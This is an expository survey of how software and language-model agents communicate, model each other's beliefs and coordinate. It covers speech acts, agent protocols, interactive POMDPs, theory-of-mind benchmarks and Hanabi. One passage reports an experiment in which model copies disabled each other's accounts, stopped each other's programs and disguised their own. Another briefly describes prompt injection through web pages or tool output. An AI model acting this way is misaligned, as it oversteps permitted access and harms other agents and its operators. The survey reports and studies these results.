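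The fact itself takes longer to establish, because for a fact about the dock, $\mathit{Pub}_G\,p$ holds only when every member of the group is on record as believing *p*. So *b* can acknowledge *a*'s report and still prevent "dock 3 is free" from becoming an established fact.

The earlier proof showed only that *a* can't sincerely say "dock 3 is free, and I don't believe it". Here, saying it would put contradictory beliefs on the public record, so *b* can reject it without knowing whether *a* is sincere.

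Different groups can establish contradictory statements. Suppose *a* and another monitor, *c*, agree in private that dock 3 is occupied. When *b* joins the conversation, *a* says that the dock is free, and all three accept this. Gaudou and colleagues allow both statements to be established, each in its own group. They show that their notion of what is established matches what Matthias Nickles and colleagues call ostensible beliefs, which an agent displays to a particular audience. Here *c* has evidence that *a* is insincere or has changed its mind, but *b* does not, because it saw only the second conversation.

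Gaudou and colleagues also use the public record to define commitment. Asserting *p* puts it on record that *a* believes *p*, while conceding *p* only puts it on record that *a* doesn't believe the opposite. Unlike Singh, they don't say what *a* owes anyone if *p* turns out to be false, and they have no operator for authority. They also assume it is common knowledge that everyone in the group perceives every message correctly, an assumption that fails over an unreliable radio.

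### Keeping score

The philosopher Robert Brandom offers another way to describe a conversation without referring to the participants' mental states. According to Kibble's *Communication Breakdown*, Brandom holds that a speaker who asserts something commits to defending it and licenses others to assert it. Each participant keeps a "deontic scoreboard" of what everyone is committed to and which of those commitments they are entitled to.

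The scoreboards can differ. *b* has only *a*'s report to go on, so it scores *a* as both committed and entitled to "dock 3 is free". Another monitor, *c*, can see a truck in the dock, so it scores *a* as committed but not entitled. If *b* passes the report on and a driver challenges it, *b* can refer the driver to *a*. Once *a* loses its entitlement because of the frozen camera, *b* loses its own too, because it relied on *a*.

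Doubting a claim also requires a reason. Kibble discusses the claim "Yesterday I was at home alone", which most people would accept without proof. A police officer might not, if a camera had recorded someone of the speaker's description stealing records at the time. This suggests that *b* should accept ordinary reports by default and ask for evidence when something conflicts with them. A designer would still have to decide how much conflict justifies asking.

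Speakers are also committed to what follows from their words, whether or not they notice. This makes sense as a rule about commitments, though it was an awkward idealisation in the logic of belief. If *a* says that dock 3 is free, and that the crane is idle whenever dock 3 is free, *b* can hold *a* to the conclusion that the crane is idle.

An earlier paper, *Speech Acts, commitment and multi-agent communication* (Kibble, 2006), proposed these scoreboards as the basis for an agent language and outlined how selected messages would update them. Kibble is less hopeful about rightness, arguing in *Communication Breakdown* that the social norms behind it resist formalisation and that instrumental reasoning can't replace them. This seems right about tact, but too pessimistic about a yard with a written list of who may release which dock. Such a yard would need a separate column for standing, since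 a clear view of dock 3 entitles the robot to believe that the dock is free but not to make announcements.

### AgentSpeak

If all the agents are written in the same programming language, designers can define belief by what the program stores. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2007) does this for AgentSpeak, in which an agent has a list of beliefs and a library of plans. "Agent *b* believes *p*" then means that *p* is on *b*'s list, and anyone with access to the program can check this. The definition doesn't extend to agents written in other languages.

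The rules mainly specify what the hearer does. When *b* receives "tell *p*" from *a*, a function named SocAcc, short for "socially acceptable", determines whether *b* processes the message. If not, *b* discards it without replying. Otherwise, *b* adds *p* to its beliefs with the source attached, written *p*[*a*]. If *c* says the same, *b* records *c* as a second source. If *a* later retracts its report with "untell", *b* removes *a* as a source and drops the belief if no other source remains.

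SocAcc is the obvious place to check appropriateness. It can depend on the sender, the type of message and the content, so *b* could accept the robot's reports about spills and ignore its reports about docks. But Vieira and colleagues leave the designer to write the function. The source labels also help *b* only if its plans refer to them. In their example, a commander robot sends firefighters towards a fire whether it saw the fire itself or heard about it from another robot.

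The rules treat spontaneous reports and answers differently. An agent *a* can send "tell *p*" without having *p* on its list, so it can lie. But if *b* asks whether *p* and *a* accepts the question, *a*'s interpreter looks up *p* in the list and composes the answer automatically. Answers are therefore guaranteed to be sincere, provided that *a* runs the standard interpreter.

Vieira and colleagues leave mutual belief out of the language because no implementation could achieve it when messages may get lost. They offer a more modest "shared belief" instead, in which each agent believes *p* and has the other on record as a source for it. Three short plans produce it:

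1. If *a* doesn't yet hold *p* as its own belief, it adds *p* to its list.
2. It tells *b* that *p*, and asks *b* to reach the same shared belief.
3. Agent *b* runs the same plans, and each agent stops once it has both entries.

They prove that the agents will eventually reach agreement if messages arrive, both accept the requests and nothing else deletes the entries. But in the first step, *b* forms its own belief about dock 3 because *a* asked for agreement, without checking the dock. This is fine for settling on a name, but for reports about the dock it would be safer for *b* to stop at *p*[*a*], which correctly records *a* as *b*'s only source.

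### What language-model agents use now

The protocols that connect language-model agents leave most of these questions open. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect AI applications to tools and data. Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 to let agents give each other tasks, and handed it to the Linux Foundation that June. The table describes A2A and the November 2025 version of MCP.

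| | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Structured requests and replies. Each tool has a schema for its inputs and may have one for its outputs | Messages and results made up of text, files or structured data |
| Identity | Names that each side reports for itself, with an optional login for remote servers | An "agent card" listing the agent's provider, skills and login methods, which the provider may sign |
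| Task state | An experimental feature, with states such as "working" and "completed" | States such as "submitted", "working", "input required", "completed", "failed" and "rejected" |
| Authority | What a logged-in client may access | What a logged-in client may ask for, as each server decides |
| Kind of speech act | No general label | No general label |
| Sincerity | No requirement | No requirement |

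Suppose *b* uses A2A to ask *a* whether dock 3 is free. Agent *a* replies "yes" and marks the task as completed. The format is correct and the state is valid even if *a* is lying, because "completed" means only that *a* has finished. An MCP tool could also return a "free" field with the value "true", which fits the schema even if the dock is occupied.

In MCP, a tool can carry hints about its own behavior, for example that it only reads data, but the specification warns that these may be inaccurate and that clients shouldn't rely on them when the server is untrusted. A2A treats agents as opaque, so they can work together without revealing their memory or reasoning. This protects trade secrets, but *b* couldn't check a FIPA-style precondition as a result.

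Defenders of this minimal approach can argue that language models don't need labels. A model can recognise "I'll keep dock 3 free until noon" as a promise, whereas FIPA's programs needed a label to tell a promise from a report. Simple protocols are also easier to adopt. But *a* and *b* may interpret the same sentence differently, and neither protocol has a rule for deciding which of them is right or what *a* owes if the dock is occupied before noon.

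The missing distinction between reports and orders is also a security problem. In prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction such as "release dock 3" in a web page or a tool's output, and a model that should treat the text as information may obey it. Labeling each message as a report or an order wouldn't be enough to prevent this, because the attacker could write a false label. Agent *b* also has to check whether the source has the authority to give that order, which is the practical commitment in Singh's rows for "permit" and "forbid".

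### Proposals to add what is missing

*A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, by Charles Fleming and colleagues (2025), proposes bringing back speech acts. One layer would standardise labels such as "request" and "inform", and in another, agents would agree on a shared set of concepts before they start work. The second layer could have caught the misunderstanding in the renumbered yard, where two agents used "dock 3" for different docks. The labels would help less unless the standard also defined what a sender commits to by using them.

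Most other work concerns authority. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues extend existing login standards so that a service can verify which person an agent acts for and what that person has allowed it to do. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology started an initiative on standards for AI agents that includes identity and authorisation.

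Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from September 2025, is the closest of these to Singh's commitments. Before an agent buys something, the user signs a digital "mandate" that lists either the exact purchase or, if the user won't be present, the conditions the agent must meet. In a dispute, the signed mandates show who authorised what. A yard manager could similarly sign a statement that *a* may release dock 3 until noon, and *b* could check it before sending a truck.

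Signatures can't show that the dock is free or that *a* believes it. Li and colleagues' 2026 proposal to log the evidence behind each change of belief would do more to support the claim that the dock is free, as long as the evidence is genuine. Sincerity remains the hardest claim to support, but signed messages would make lying riskier. If *a* told *b* that dock 3 was free and told *c* a minute later that it was occupied, *b* and *c* could compare messages, and *a* couldn't deny having sent either one.

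## Agents that model each other's beliefs

Signed messages give *b* a record of what *a* has said, but *b* often needs to predict what *a* will do next. If both agents have a truck to unload, *b* needs to predict which dock *a* will choose, and *a*'s choice depends partly on what it expects *b* to do. Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from these. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; first published in 2005) describes one of the most explicit versions for software, the interactive POMDP.

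### Interactive POMDPs

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a planning problem for an agent that can't see the whole state of the world. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state, updates these probabilities after every action and observation, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. A POMDP represents other agents only as noise, so *b* might assume, for example, that another agent takes dock 3 one time in ten, whatever has happened so far.

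In an interactive POMDP, *b* has beliefs about interactive states, each of which combines a physical state of the yard with a model of *a*. The model can be a simple habit, such as choosing docks at random. It can also include *a*'s beliefs, preferences and abilities, in which case *b* predicts *a*'s action by working out what would be best for *a* given those beliefs. If *S* is the set of physical states and $M_{a,l}$ the set of models of *a* at level *l*, then *b*'s interactive states are

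$$IS_{b,0}=S,\qquad IS_{b,l}=S\times M_{a,\,l-1}\quad (l\ge 1).$$

At level 0, *b* has beliefs only about the docks. At level 1, it also has beliefs about what *a* believes about the docks. At level 2, it has beliefs about what *a* believes about *b*'s beliefs.

Suppose *b* does *y* and then observes *o*. Its new belief in a physical state *s′* and a model *m′* of *a* is

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{Bel}'_b(s',m')\;\propto\;&\sum_{s,\,m}\mathrm{Bel}_b(s,m)\sum_{x}\Pr(x\mid m)\,T(s'\mid s,x,y)\,O_b(o\mid s',x,y)\\ &\times\sum_{o_a}O_a(o_a\mid s',x,y)\,\big[\,m'=\mathrm{update}(m,x,o_a)\,\big].\end{aligned}$$

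The bracket equals 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise. In words, *b* does the following for each state and model it considers possible:

1. It solves *a*'s planning problem to find the probability of each action *x*.
2. It works out how the two agents' actions would change the yard (*T*) and how likely they would make its own observation ($O_b$).
3. It considers everything *a* might have observed ($o_a$), and updates *a*'s beliefs as *a* would.

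Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that neither agent can observe or alter the other's model directly. Agent *a* can therefore change *b*'s beliefs only by giving *b* something to observe, such as a message or a moving truck.

### A second level at dock 3

Suppose *a* has told *b* that dock 3 is free, and both agents know that dock 4 is free too. A truck saves 10 minutes if it has dock 3 to itself and 6 minutes if it has dock 4 to itself. If both trucks go to the same dock, neither saves any time. Agent *b* has acknowledged the report, but 20% of acknowledgements get lost. If this one is lost, *a* will assume that *b* still relies on the printed schedule, which lists dock 3 as occupied.

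Agent *b* reasons at level 2. If *a* thinks *b* believes dock 3 is free, *a* will expect *b* there and choose dock 4. If *a* thinks *b* believes dock 3 is occupied, *a* will choose dock 3. So *b* expects to save 0.8 × 10 = 8 minutes at dock 3 and 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 at dock 4.

Before *b*'s truck leaves, a camera that is right 90% of the time shows *a*'s truck turning towards dock 3.

| What *a* thinks *b* believes about dock 3 | Probability before | Where *a* would go | Chance of that camera picture | Probability after |
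|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is free | 0.8 | Dock 4 | 0.1 | 0.31 |
| It is occupied | 0.2 | Dock 3 | 0.9 | 0.69 |

Now dock 3 is worth 3.1 minutes and dock 4 is worth 4.2, so *b* changes its plan. It has the same information about the docks as before, but it has learned that its acknowledgement probably got lost.

If *b* reasoned only at level 1, it would expect *a* to take the nearer dock without considering *b*. So *b* would choose dock 4 from the start and find *a*'s truck there 80% of the time.

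Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's example has one level of nesting. Two agents face two doors, one hiding a prize and the other a tiger. They can open a door or listen for growls, which indicate the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. When either agent opens a door, the tiger's position is reset at random, so earlier growls become useless. An agent that treats the other as noise assumes a 20% chance that the other will open a door on any turn. In a three-turn game, an agent that models the other's beliefs, and has just heard a growl but no creaking door, estimates that chance at about 3% for the next turn. It can therefore rely more on what it has heard, and it expects a higher total reward.

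### What depth costs

*Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) explains that *b*'s belief update requires computing *a*'s, which requires computing *b*'s, and so on down to level 0. If *b* considers at most *M* models at each level, planning at level *l* requires solving on the order of $M^l$ ordinary POMDPs, each of which is hard to solve exactly. With ten models per level, that is about 100 POMDPs at level 2 and 100,000 at level 5.

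Additional agents also increase the computation, because *b* needs a model of each one. According to *Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (2015), a 2014 method produced good plans for groups of five agents in problems with no special structure to exploit.

No amount of computing would make *b* perfectly optimal, because *b* would have to model *a* modelling *b*, and so on without end. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this impossibility to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. A practical agent has to stop at some level of nesting, and may then fail to predict an agent that reasons more deeply.

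Designers usually stop at level 2. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) do so in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* because higher levels take more computation and studies suggest that people rarely go further. In *Cognitive Architecture for Mutual Modelling*, Jacq, Johal and colleagues (2016) designed a robot that children teach to write. The robot needs a model of how the child sees it so that it can convincingly appear to struggle. They leave out higher levels because these are too hard to process in real time. Both settings are cooperative, though, and a competing agent has more reason to go one level further.

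### Cheaper ways to model another agent

*Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) predicts the other agent's strategy in advance by solving a simpler problem in which the state of the world is visible. The agent then has to track only the physical state. This takes much less computation, but the agent no longer tracks what the other agent believes, which is what *a* got wrong about *b* at dock 3.

Another method starts from behaviour and works backwards. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum called this inverse planning in 2009, and later extended it to a Bayesian theory of mind that infers beliefs and desires together:

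$$P(\text{belief},\text{goal}\mid\text{actions})\;\propto\;P(\text{actions}\mid\text{belief},\text{goal})\;P(\text{belief},\text{goal}).$$

In one example, a student walks past a Korean food truck to look round a corner, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Observers infer that he was hoping for a third truck, which wasn't there.

In the yard, suppose *b* thinks there is a 30% chance that *a* believes dock 3 is occupied. Then *a*'s truck drives past dock 3 to dock 4. If *a* would do this 95% of the time when it believed dock 3 was occupied, and 10% otherwise, the probability rises to about 80%. Agent *b* learns this without a message, and could compare it with what *a* says. But *a* may just prefer dock 4, and *b* needs to know something about *a*'s goals to distinguish the two explanations.

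Jacq and colleagues propose a similar inference for their robot. If the robot points at an object and the child looks at the robot's hand instead, the robot can infer that the child probably hasn't understood and exaggerate the gesture.

*An ascription-based approach to Speech Acts*, by Lee and Wilks, describes ViewGen, a program that computes nested beliefs only when a dialogue requires them. By default, ViewGen assumes that others share its ordinary beliefs, such as that the world is round, unless it has evidence to the contrary. It also uses stereotypes, such as that doctors know medicine. To predict someone's plan, it runs its own planner on the beliefs it has attributed to them and fills in missing beliefs as it goes.

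Lee and Wilks accept that, for any depth of nested beliefs, somebody can invent a conversation that requires it. But Lee found no real dialogues that needed more than two levels, and speakers quickly corrected their mistakes about which beliefs they shared. The default rule, that an agent assumes others share its beliefs, is less suitable for news. If agent *a*'s camera showed that dock 3 was free, and *a* assumed that agent *b* already knew this, *a* would have no reason to report it.

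An agent can also learn to predict others without solving their planning problems. In 2018 Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind trained a neural network, ToMnet, to predict what simulated agents on a small grid would do next, using a list of numbers that summarised each agent's past behaviour. When an object moved while an agent couldn't see it, ToMnet predicted that the agent would head for the object's old location. ToMnet needed a lot of training on similar agents in similar grids, whereas a language model can make a guess about an agent from a written description alone.

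### Stories about false beliefs

ToMnet's moved-object test is a version of a test for children. In the children's test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves the marble to a box. A child who understands that Sally has a false belief will say that Sally will look in the basket.

Language models do well on such stories, but they may have seen similar ones in training. A correct answer also doesn't show that a model would act on it. *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes literal theory of mind (predicting what others will do) from functional theory of mind (adapting to them). *DialToM* (2026) uses the same distinction to separate tasks about a speaker's state of mind from tasks about how a conversation will continue.

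*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) found that the leading models of the time were much better at inferring what people know than at predicting what they will do. In one story, Mary picks up a can of crisps that have gone mouldy inside and walks to the till. Models could usually work out that she didn't know about the mould, but were much worse at predicting that she would pay.

Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, replaced the stories with a game. Two copies of a model each play a character and must choose the same word from a list without communicating. In one scenario, the characters are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The prompts state who knows what, and that both players know this. The table shows how often both players chose the word the researchers expected.

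| Who knows the other's job | Expected word | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Most of the other 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players | "stitches" | Nearly 100% | Under half |
| Only the tailor | "scalpel" | Nearly 100% | About 20–30% |
| Neither | "bicycle" | Struggled without a prompt to consider the other player | 10–30% with that prompt, almost never without it |

When the tailor knew the surgeon's job but the surgeon didn't know the tailor's, the tailor often failed to allow for this. When neither knew the other's job, players tended to choose the word that fitted their own. Both mistakes resemble applying ViewGen's default rule in cases it doesn't fit. In many failed games, though, the models correctly described what each player knew but still chose different words.

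Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word only about 6% of the time, so most models did better than chance when one player knew more. Most of the models were fairly small, with at most 31 billion parameters, and the only one Rocca and colleagues class as a frontier model did far better. They have no human results for comparison.

### Does an explicit theory-of-mind step help?

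In that game, a prompt to think about the other player helped when neither knew the other's job. Other experiments have had mixed results. In *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Kostka and Chudziak (2026) had three agents deliver food, medicine and security to a city of four districts, one of which was the depot. Each district used up 10 units of each resource every turn. A district's health started at 100 and fell by 5 or 10 points when a resource ran low. Each agent had up to seven turns and could post messages to a shared memory.

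The researchers tested five models with no additions, with a section for beliefs about the other agents, with a section for the agent's own beliefs, and with both sections. A logic program checked the agent's own beliefs for contradictions, and the agent had up to three attempts to fix them.

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | High health scores in all four arrangements |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Similar to GPT-4o |
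| GPT-4o-mini | Intermediate and variable |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Lowest overall, but better with both additions |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Best with only the section on other agents, worse when the other section was added |

Kostka and Chudziak suggest that the additions overload weaker models, which often predicted the other agents wrongly. This doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo improved. They did no formal significance tests, and all five models are now old. The logic check is also limited, because an agent's beliefs can be consistent and still wrong about the other agents.

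A larger experiment found that predicting each other's actions hurt the agents' performance. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) gave a robot and a simulated human 1,000 household tasks, such as moving plates to the kitchen. The same language model controlled both agents, but they couldn't send each other messages. In some runs, each agent could see what the other was doing when they were in the same room, and in some, each had to predict the other's next action before choosing its own. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

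| Model | Neither | Prediction only | Sight only | Sight and prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9 | 55.0 | 58.8 | 56.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0 | 72.9 | 76.2 | 72.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 80.4 | 76.0 | 81.2 | 79.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82.3 | 75.2 | 83.6 | 78.4 |

Sight also reduced the share of unnecessary actions, from 44% to 33% for Gemini and from 38% to 28% for DeepSeek. Predicting the other agent's actions lowered the success rate by 2 to 7 percentage points in 15 of 16 comparisons, including those from further runs in which the agents pooled what they knew about objects. Agents seem to have acted on their predictions and left jobs undone because they thought the other agent was handling them. The predictions were often wrong. Even with full knowledge of the house, the Llama models mispredicted the type of the other agent's next action more than half the time.

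Each arrangement was run only once, but the result was too consistent across models to be an accident. Replies were limited to 250 tokens (word fragments), so the prediction may have left less room for planning.

Pooling knowledge about objects shortened the tasks by up to 25%, but made the smallest model less successful unless it could also see the other agent. The pooled information wasn't labelled with its source, and the researchers think the model couldn't infer why objects had moved. Source labels like those in AgentSpeak would have helped it do so.

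A written prediction usually names one action, whereas an interactive POMDP gives a probability to each of several possibilities, like the 31% and 69% at dock 3. In *ToM2Vec*, Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026) think this is why written theory of mind works poorly. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to produce ten vectors, or lists of numbers, that summarise its partner's likely reasoning, and to use them before it acts. The model learned to match these to vectors taken from the partner's actual reasoning. The table gives average scores in Overcooked, a cooking game for two players.

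| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| No partner model | 94.7 |
| Prompt to reason about the partner | 96.4 |
| Training to describe the partner's reasoning in words | 97.6 |
| Majority vote of three attempts, with no partner model | 98.7 |
| ToM2Vec | 106.7 |
| Being told the partner's actual intention | 117.7 |

The prompt did no better than a majority vote, so its small benefit may have come from extra computation. It was more useful in a negotiation game, where it raised the share of successful deals from 62% to 68%, compared with 71% for ToM2Vec. The trained model also did better than the untrained one when its partner was GPT-5.4, which it had never been paired with in training. People can't read the vectors, however, so an inspector couldn't easily tell what *b* assumed about *a*.

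### When both agents think equally hard

Mu and colleagues argue that theory of mind can also fail to help when both agents reason at the same level. In their simplest game, two agents each choose A or B for 15 rounds, and both earn 5 points whenever they choose differently. If both have just chosen A, a level-0 agent switches to B, because B would have worked against the other's last choice. A level-1 agent expects the other to switch, so it stays with A. A level-2 agent expects the other to stay, so it switches. Two agents at the same level therefore make the same move and fail again.

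The table shows results for agents running on Llama 3.3 70B. An agent that never finished scored 30 steps on the grid and 100 in the kitchen.

| Levels of the two agents | Points in the choice game (maximum 75) | Steps to cross a grid without blocking each other | Steps to deliver soup in Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 23.4 | 96.4 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 29.7 | 83.5 |
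| 0 and 2 | 0 | 28.2 | 95.0 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 6.0 | 44.2 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 6.1 | 48.9 |

Mu and colleagues then built an agent that estimates its partner's level. It starts by giving levels 0, 1 and 2 equal weight, and multiplies a level's weight by about 0.37 whenever that level predicts the partner wrongly. It picks a level at random, in proportion to the weights, and responds to the action that level predicts. The agent scored 70 to 73 points with partners at a fixed level and 68 with a copy of itself. A version that always used the level with the best predictions so far scored 0 with its own copy, apparently because both kept adjusting at the same time.

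The agents' levels mattered less when they had three options and chose more randomly. Mismatched pairs then scored 40 to 66 points, and matched pairs scored 46 to 74. The problem is therefore most serious when there are few ways to succeed and both agents reason predictably, as with two copies of a dispatching program that each need sole use of a dock.

### Agents as tools and as peers

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with a clear request and a clear result. They do worse when they have to treat each other as distinct, long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

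In a task that was easy to divide up, 45 agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 software projects. They found 266, while agents working separately found 21 with about a quarter of the computation. Much of the difference came from where the two groups looked. In the code that both groups searched, they used similar amounts of computation per flaw.

Agents did worse when their work was interdependent. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game over 12 hours. Agents running two older models edited the same files and abandoned much of their work because the edits conflicted. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflict mostly by keeping to their own files. Only agents running Sonnet 5 shared files and still got most of their changes accepted.

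In another experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were divided among them. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

The most serious failures came from conflicting instructions. Anthropic had three copies of a model rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, stopped each other's programs and disguised their own. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or didn't end at all.

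Anthropic suspects that the older models kept escalating because they didn't consider the others' goals. The experiment didn't test this directly, and the more capable Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace. Anthropic also observes that every model understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives but wasn't disposed to act on this unprompted, so the gap between literal and functional theory of mind persists in much newer models.

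### Would conventions do better?

The philosopher Shaun Gallagher's work suggests an objection to modelling other agents' beliefs at all. He argues that people mostly understand each other by interacting, seeing what others do and responding to it, without inferring hidden mental states. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that people seldom theorise explicitly about each other in everyday life. The results above support this objection. Szlatincsán and colleagues' agents did better when they could see their partner, but predicting the partner made them do worse. In Overcooked, being told the partner's intention helped far more than guessing it.

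Conventions can also make prediction unnecessary. In Mu and colleagues' choice game, a rule that the first agent takes A and the second takes B would earn all 75 points. According to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, developers often coordinate agents by giving them fixed roles. A yard could have a rule that the agent that reports a free dock leaves it to the other.

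A defender of theory of mind can reply that rules don't cover every case. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference. Agents with conflicting instructions had no rule to follow, and before making a truce, they had to recognise that the others were obeying their own instructions. The players in Rocca and colleagues' game couldn't observe each other or ask each other questions.

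Rules also depend on expectations. If *b* follows the rule about free docks, it relies on *a* to know the rule and to know that *b* received the report. If the acknowledgement is lost, both trucks could still go to dock 3. So a convention saves *b* from simulating *a*'s reasoning, but *b* still needs at least a rough idea of what *a* believes.

The objection seems right for routine work, where it is better for *b* to look, ask or follow a rule than to guess. Nested models are worth using when *b* can't do any of these in time, or when *a* has reasons not to answer honestly.

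## Agents that keep one shared belief state

Agents *a* and *b* each have to do some work to form even a rough idea of what the other believes. They could instead keep one set of beliefs that both can compute or read. One version is the public belief state, a probability distribution over hidden facts that every agent can compute from publicly observed events alone. Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, took this idea from control theory and used it to avoid the nested models of interactive POMDPs.

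A public belief leaves out whatever only one agent can see. If only *a* can see that dock 3 is free, the dock's chance of being free may still be 50% in the public belief. Agent *a* computes the same 50% as everyone else, but it also needs to act on what it sees.

The Bayesian Action Decoder makes this possible with a public policy, which every agent runs on the public belief. Its output is a rulebook *g* that assigns an action to each thing *h* that the acting agent might privately see. The agent looks up what it actually sees and acts accordingly. The others have the same rulebook, so when they observe action *x*, they can discard every *h* that would have led to a different action:

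$$P_{\text{new}}(h)\;\propto\;P_{\text{old}}(h)\,\big[\,g(h)=x\,\big].$$

The bracket is again 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise. Every agent gets the same result, so *b* doesn't need a separate estimate of what *a* thinks *b* believes. But the rulebook and the action must be common knowledge, so the method would fail over the yard's unreliable radio.

### A game with two cards

Suppose agents *a* and *b* each draw a card that is equally likely to be red or black, and each sees only its own. Then *a* raises or lowers a flag, and raising it earns the team 1 point. After seeing the flag, *b* says whether the two cards have the same colour. A correct answer earns the team 10 points.

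If *a* always raises the flag, *b* has to guess, and the team averages 1 + 5 = 6 points. If *a* raises the flag only with a red card, *b* always answers correctly and the team averages 0.5 + 10 = 10.5. The table shows the second plan when *a* has red and *b* has black.

| Who acts | Rulebook | Action | Deals still possible (*a*'s card, *b*'s card) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | – | – | red–red, red–black, black–red, black–black |
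| *a* | Raise with red, lower with black | Raises the flag | red–red, red–black |
| *b* | "Same" with red, "different" with black | "Different" | red–black |

After *a*'s move, *a*'s card is certain under the public belief, but *b*'s is still uncertain. Agent *b* knows its own card, and its rulebook lets it use that knowledge.

The rulebook's entry for black matters even though *a* has red, because if the rulebook had been "always raise", the same raised flag would have left all four deals possible. An agent that wrongly thought a raised flag meant black would always answer incorrectly, and the team would average 0.5 points. If *a* raised the flag with a black card by mistake, even once, the public belief would give the true deal a probability of zero, and no later action could restore it.

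Agents have to experiment to find a good rulebook, but random actions are useless as signals. Foerster and colleagues give all the agents the same random seed in advance, so the agents can try out rulebooks at random and still all know which one is in use.

### The Hanabi record of 2018

Foerster and colleagues tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Together they try to play five colours of cards, each in order from 1 to 5, for up to 25 points. A player can spend a hint token to point out all the cards of one colour or number in another player's hand. Three wrong plays end the game.

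Two players can start with about 62 trillion combinations of hands, so the program estimates the public belief from samples and treats the cards as roughly independent. It averaged 24.17 points with two players and got a perfect score in 58.6% of games, while the best hand-written program averaged 23.37 points.

The agents had invented conventions. A hint of "red" or "yellow" also meant that the other player should play their newest card, which they did over 80% of the time. About 40% of the information players had about their hands came from conventions rather than from the literal hints and card counting.

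However, the Bayesian update improved the score only modestly. A neural network that received the card counts and hints, but no inferences from the other player's choices, averaged 23.92 and scored perfectly in 47.5% of games.

### Partners from another training run

Copies from the same training run share their conventions, but separate runs may produce opposite ones. Agents trained with a simplified successor of the method averaged 23.97 points with their own copies and 2.52 with agents from other runs (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021, *Off-Belief Learning*).

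Off-belief learning removes the arbitrary conventions. An agent learns a policy $\pi_1$ on the assumption that all past actions came from a fixed policy $\pi_0$ and that all future ones will come from $\pi_1$. If *o* is what the agent has seen so far, it values its position at

$$\sum_{H}\Pr(H\mid o,\,\pi_0)\;W(H),$$

where *H* runs over the full histories of the game that fit *o*. The first factor is how likely *H* would be if everyone had followed $\pi_0$, and $W(H)$ is how many points the team can expect from there on if everyone follows $\pi_1$. When $\pi_0$ is random, a hint of "yellow" means only that the cards are yellow.

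Hu and colleagues prove that every training run should then reach the same policy. In ordinary training, what an action means depends on the policy the agents are still learning, so several self-consistent policies are possible. Here $\pi_0$ fixes the meaning of past actions, so one can work out the best last move, then the best move before it, and so on back to the start.

In their small test game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light, which has no built-in meaning, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal. Conventionally trained agents used the light. When the researchers paired agents from different runs, about half the pairs scored 10 and the rest lost 10. With off-belief learning, Alice removed the barrier and every pair scored 5.

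The method can also be repeated, with each level using the one below as its $\pi_0$. A level-2 agent assumes its partner gave sensible hints, so it can infer more from them. The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi. The "human-like" partner is a program trained to imitate how people play.

| Method | Own copy | Another training run | Human-like partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
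| Other-Play, which blocks some arbitrary conventions | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

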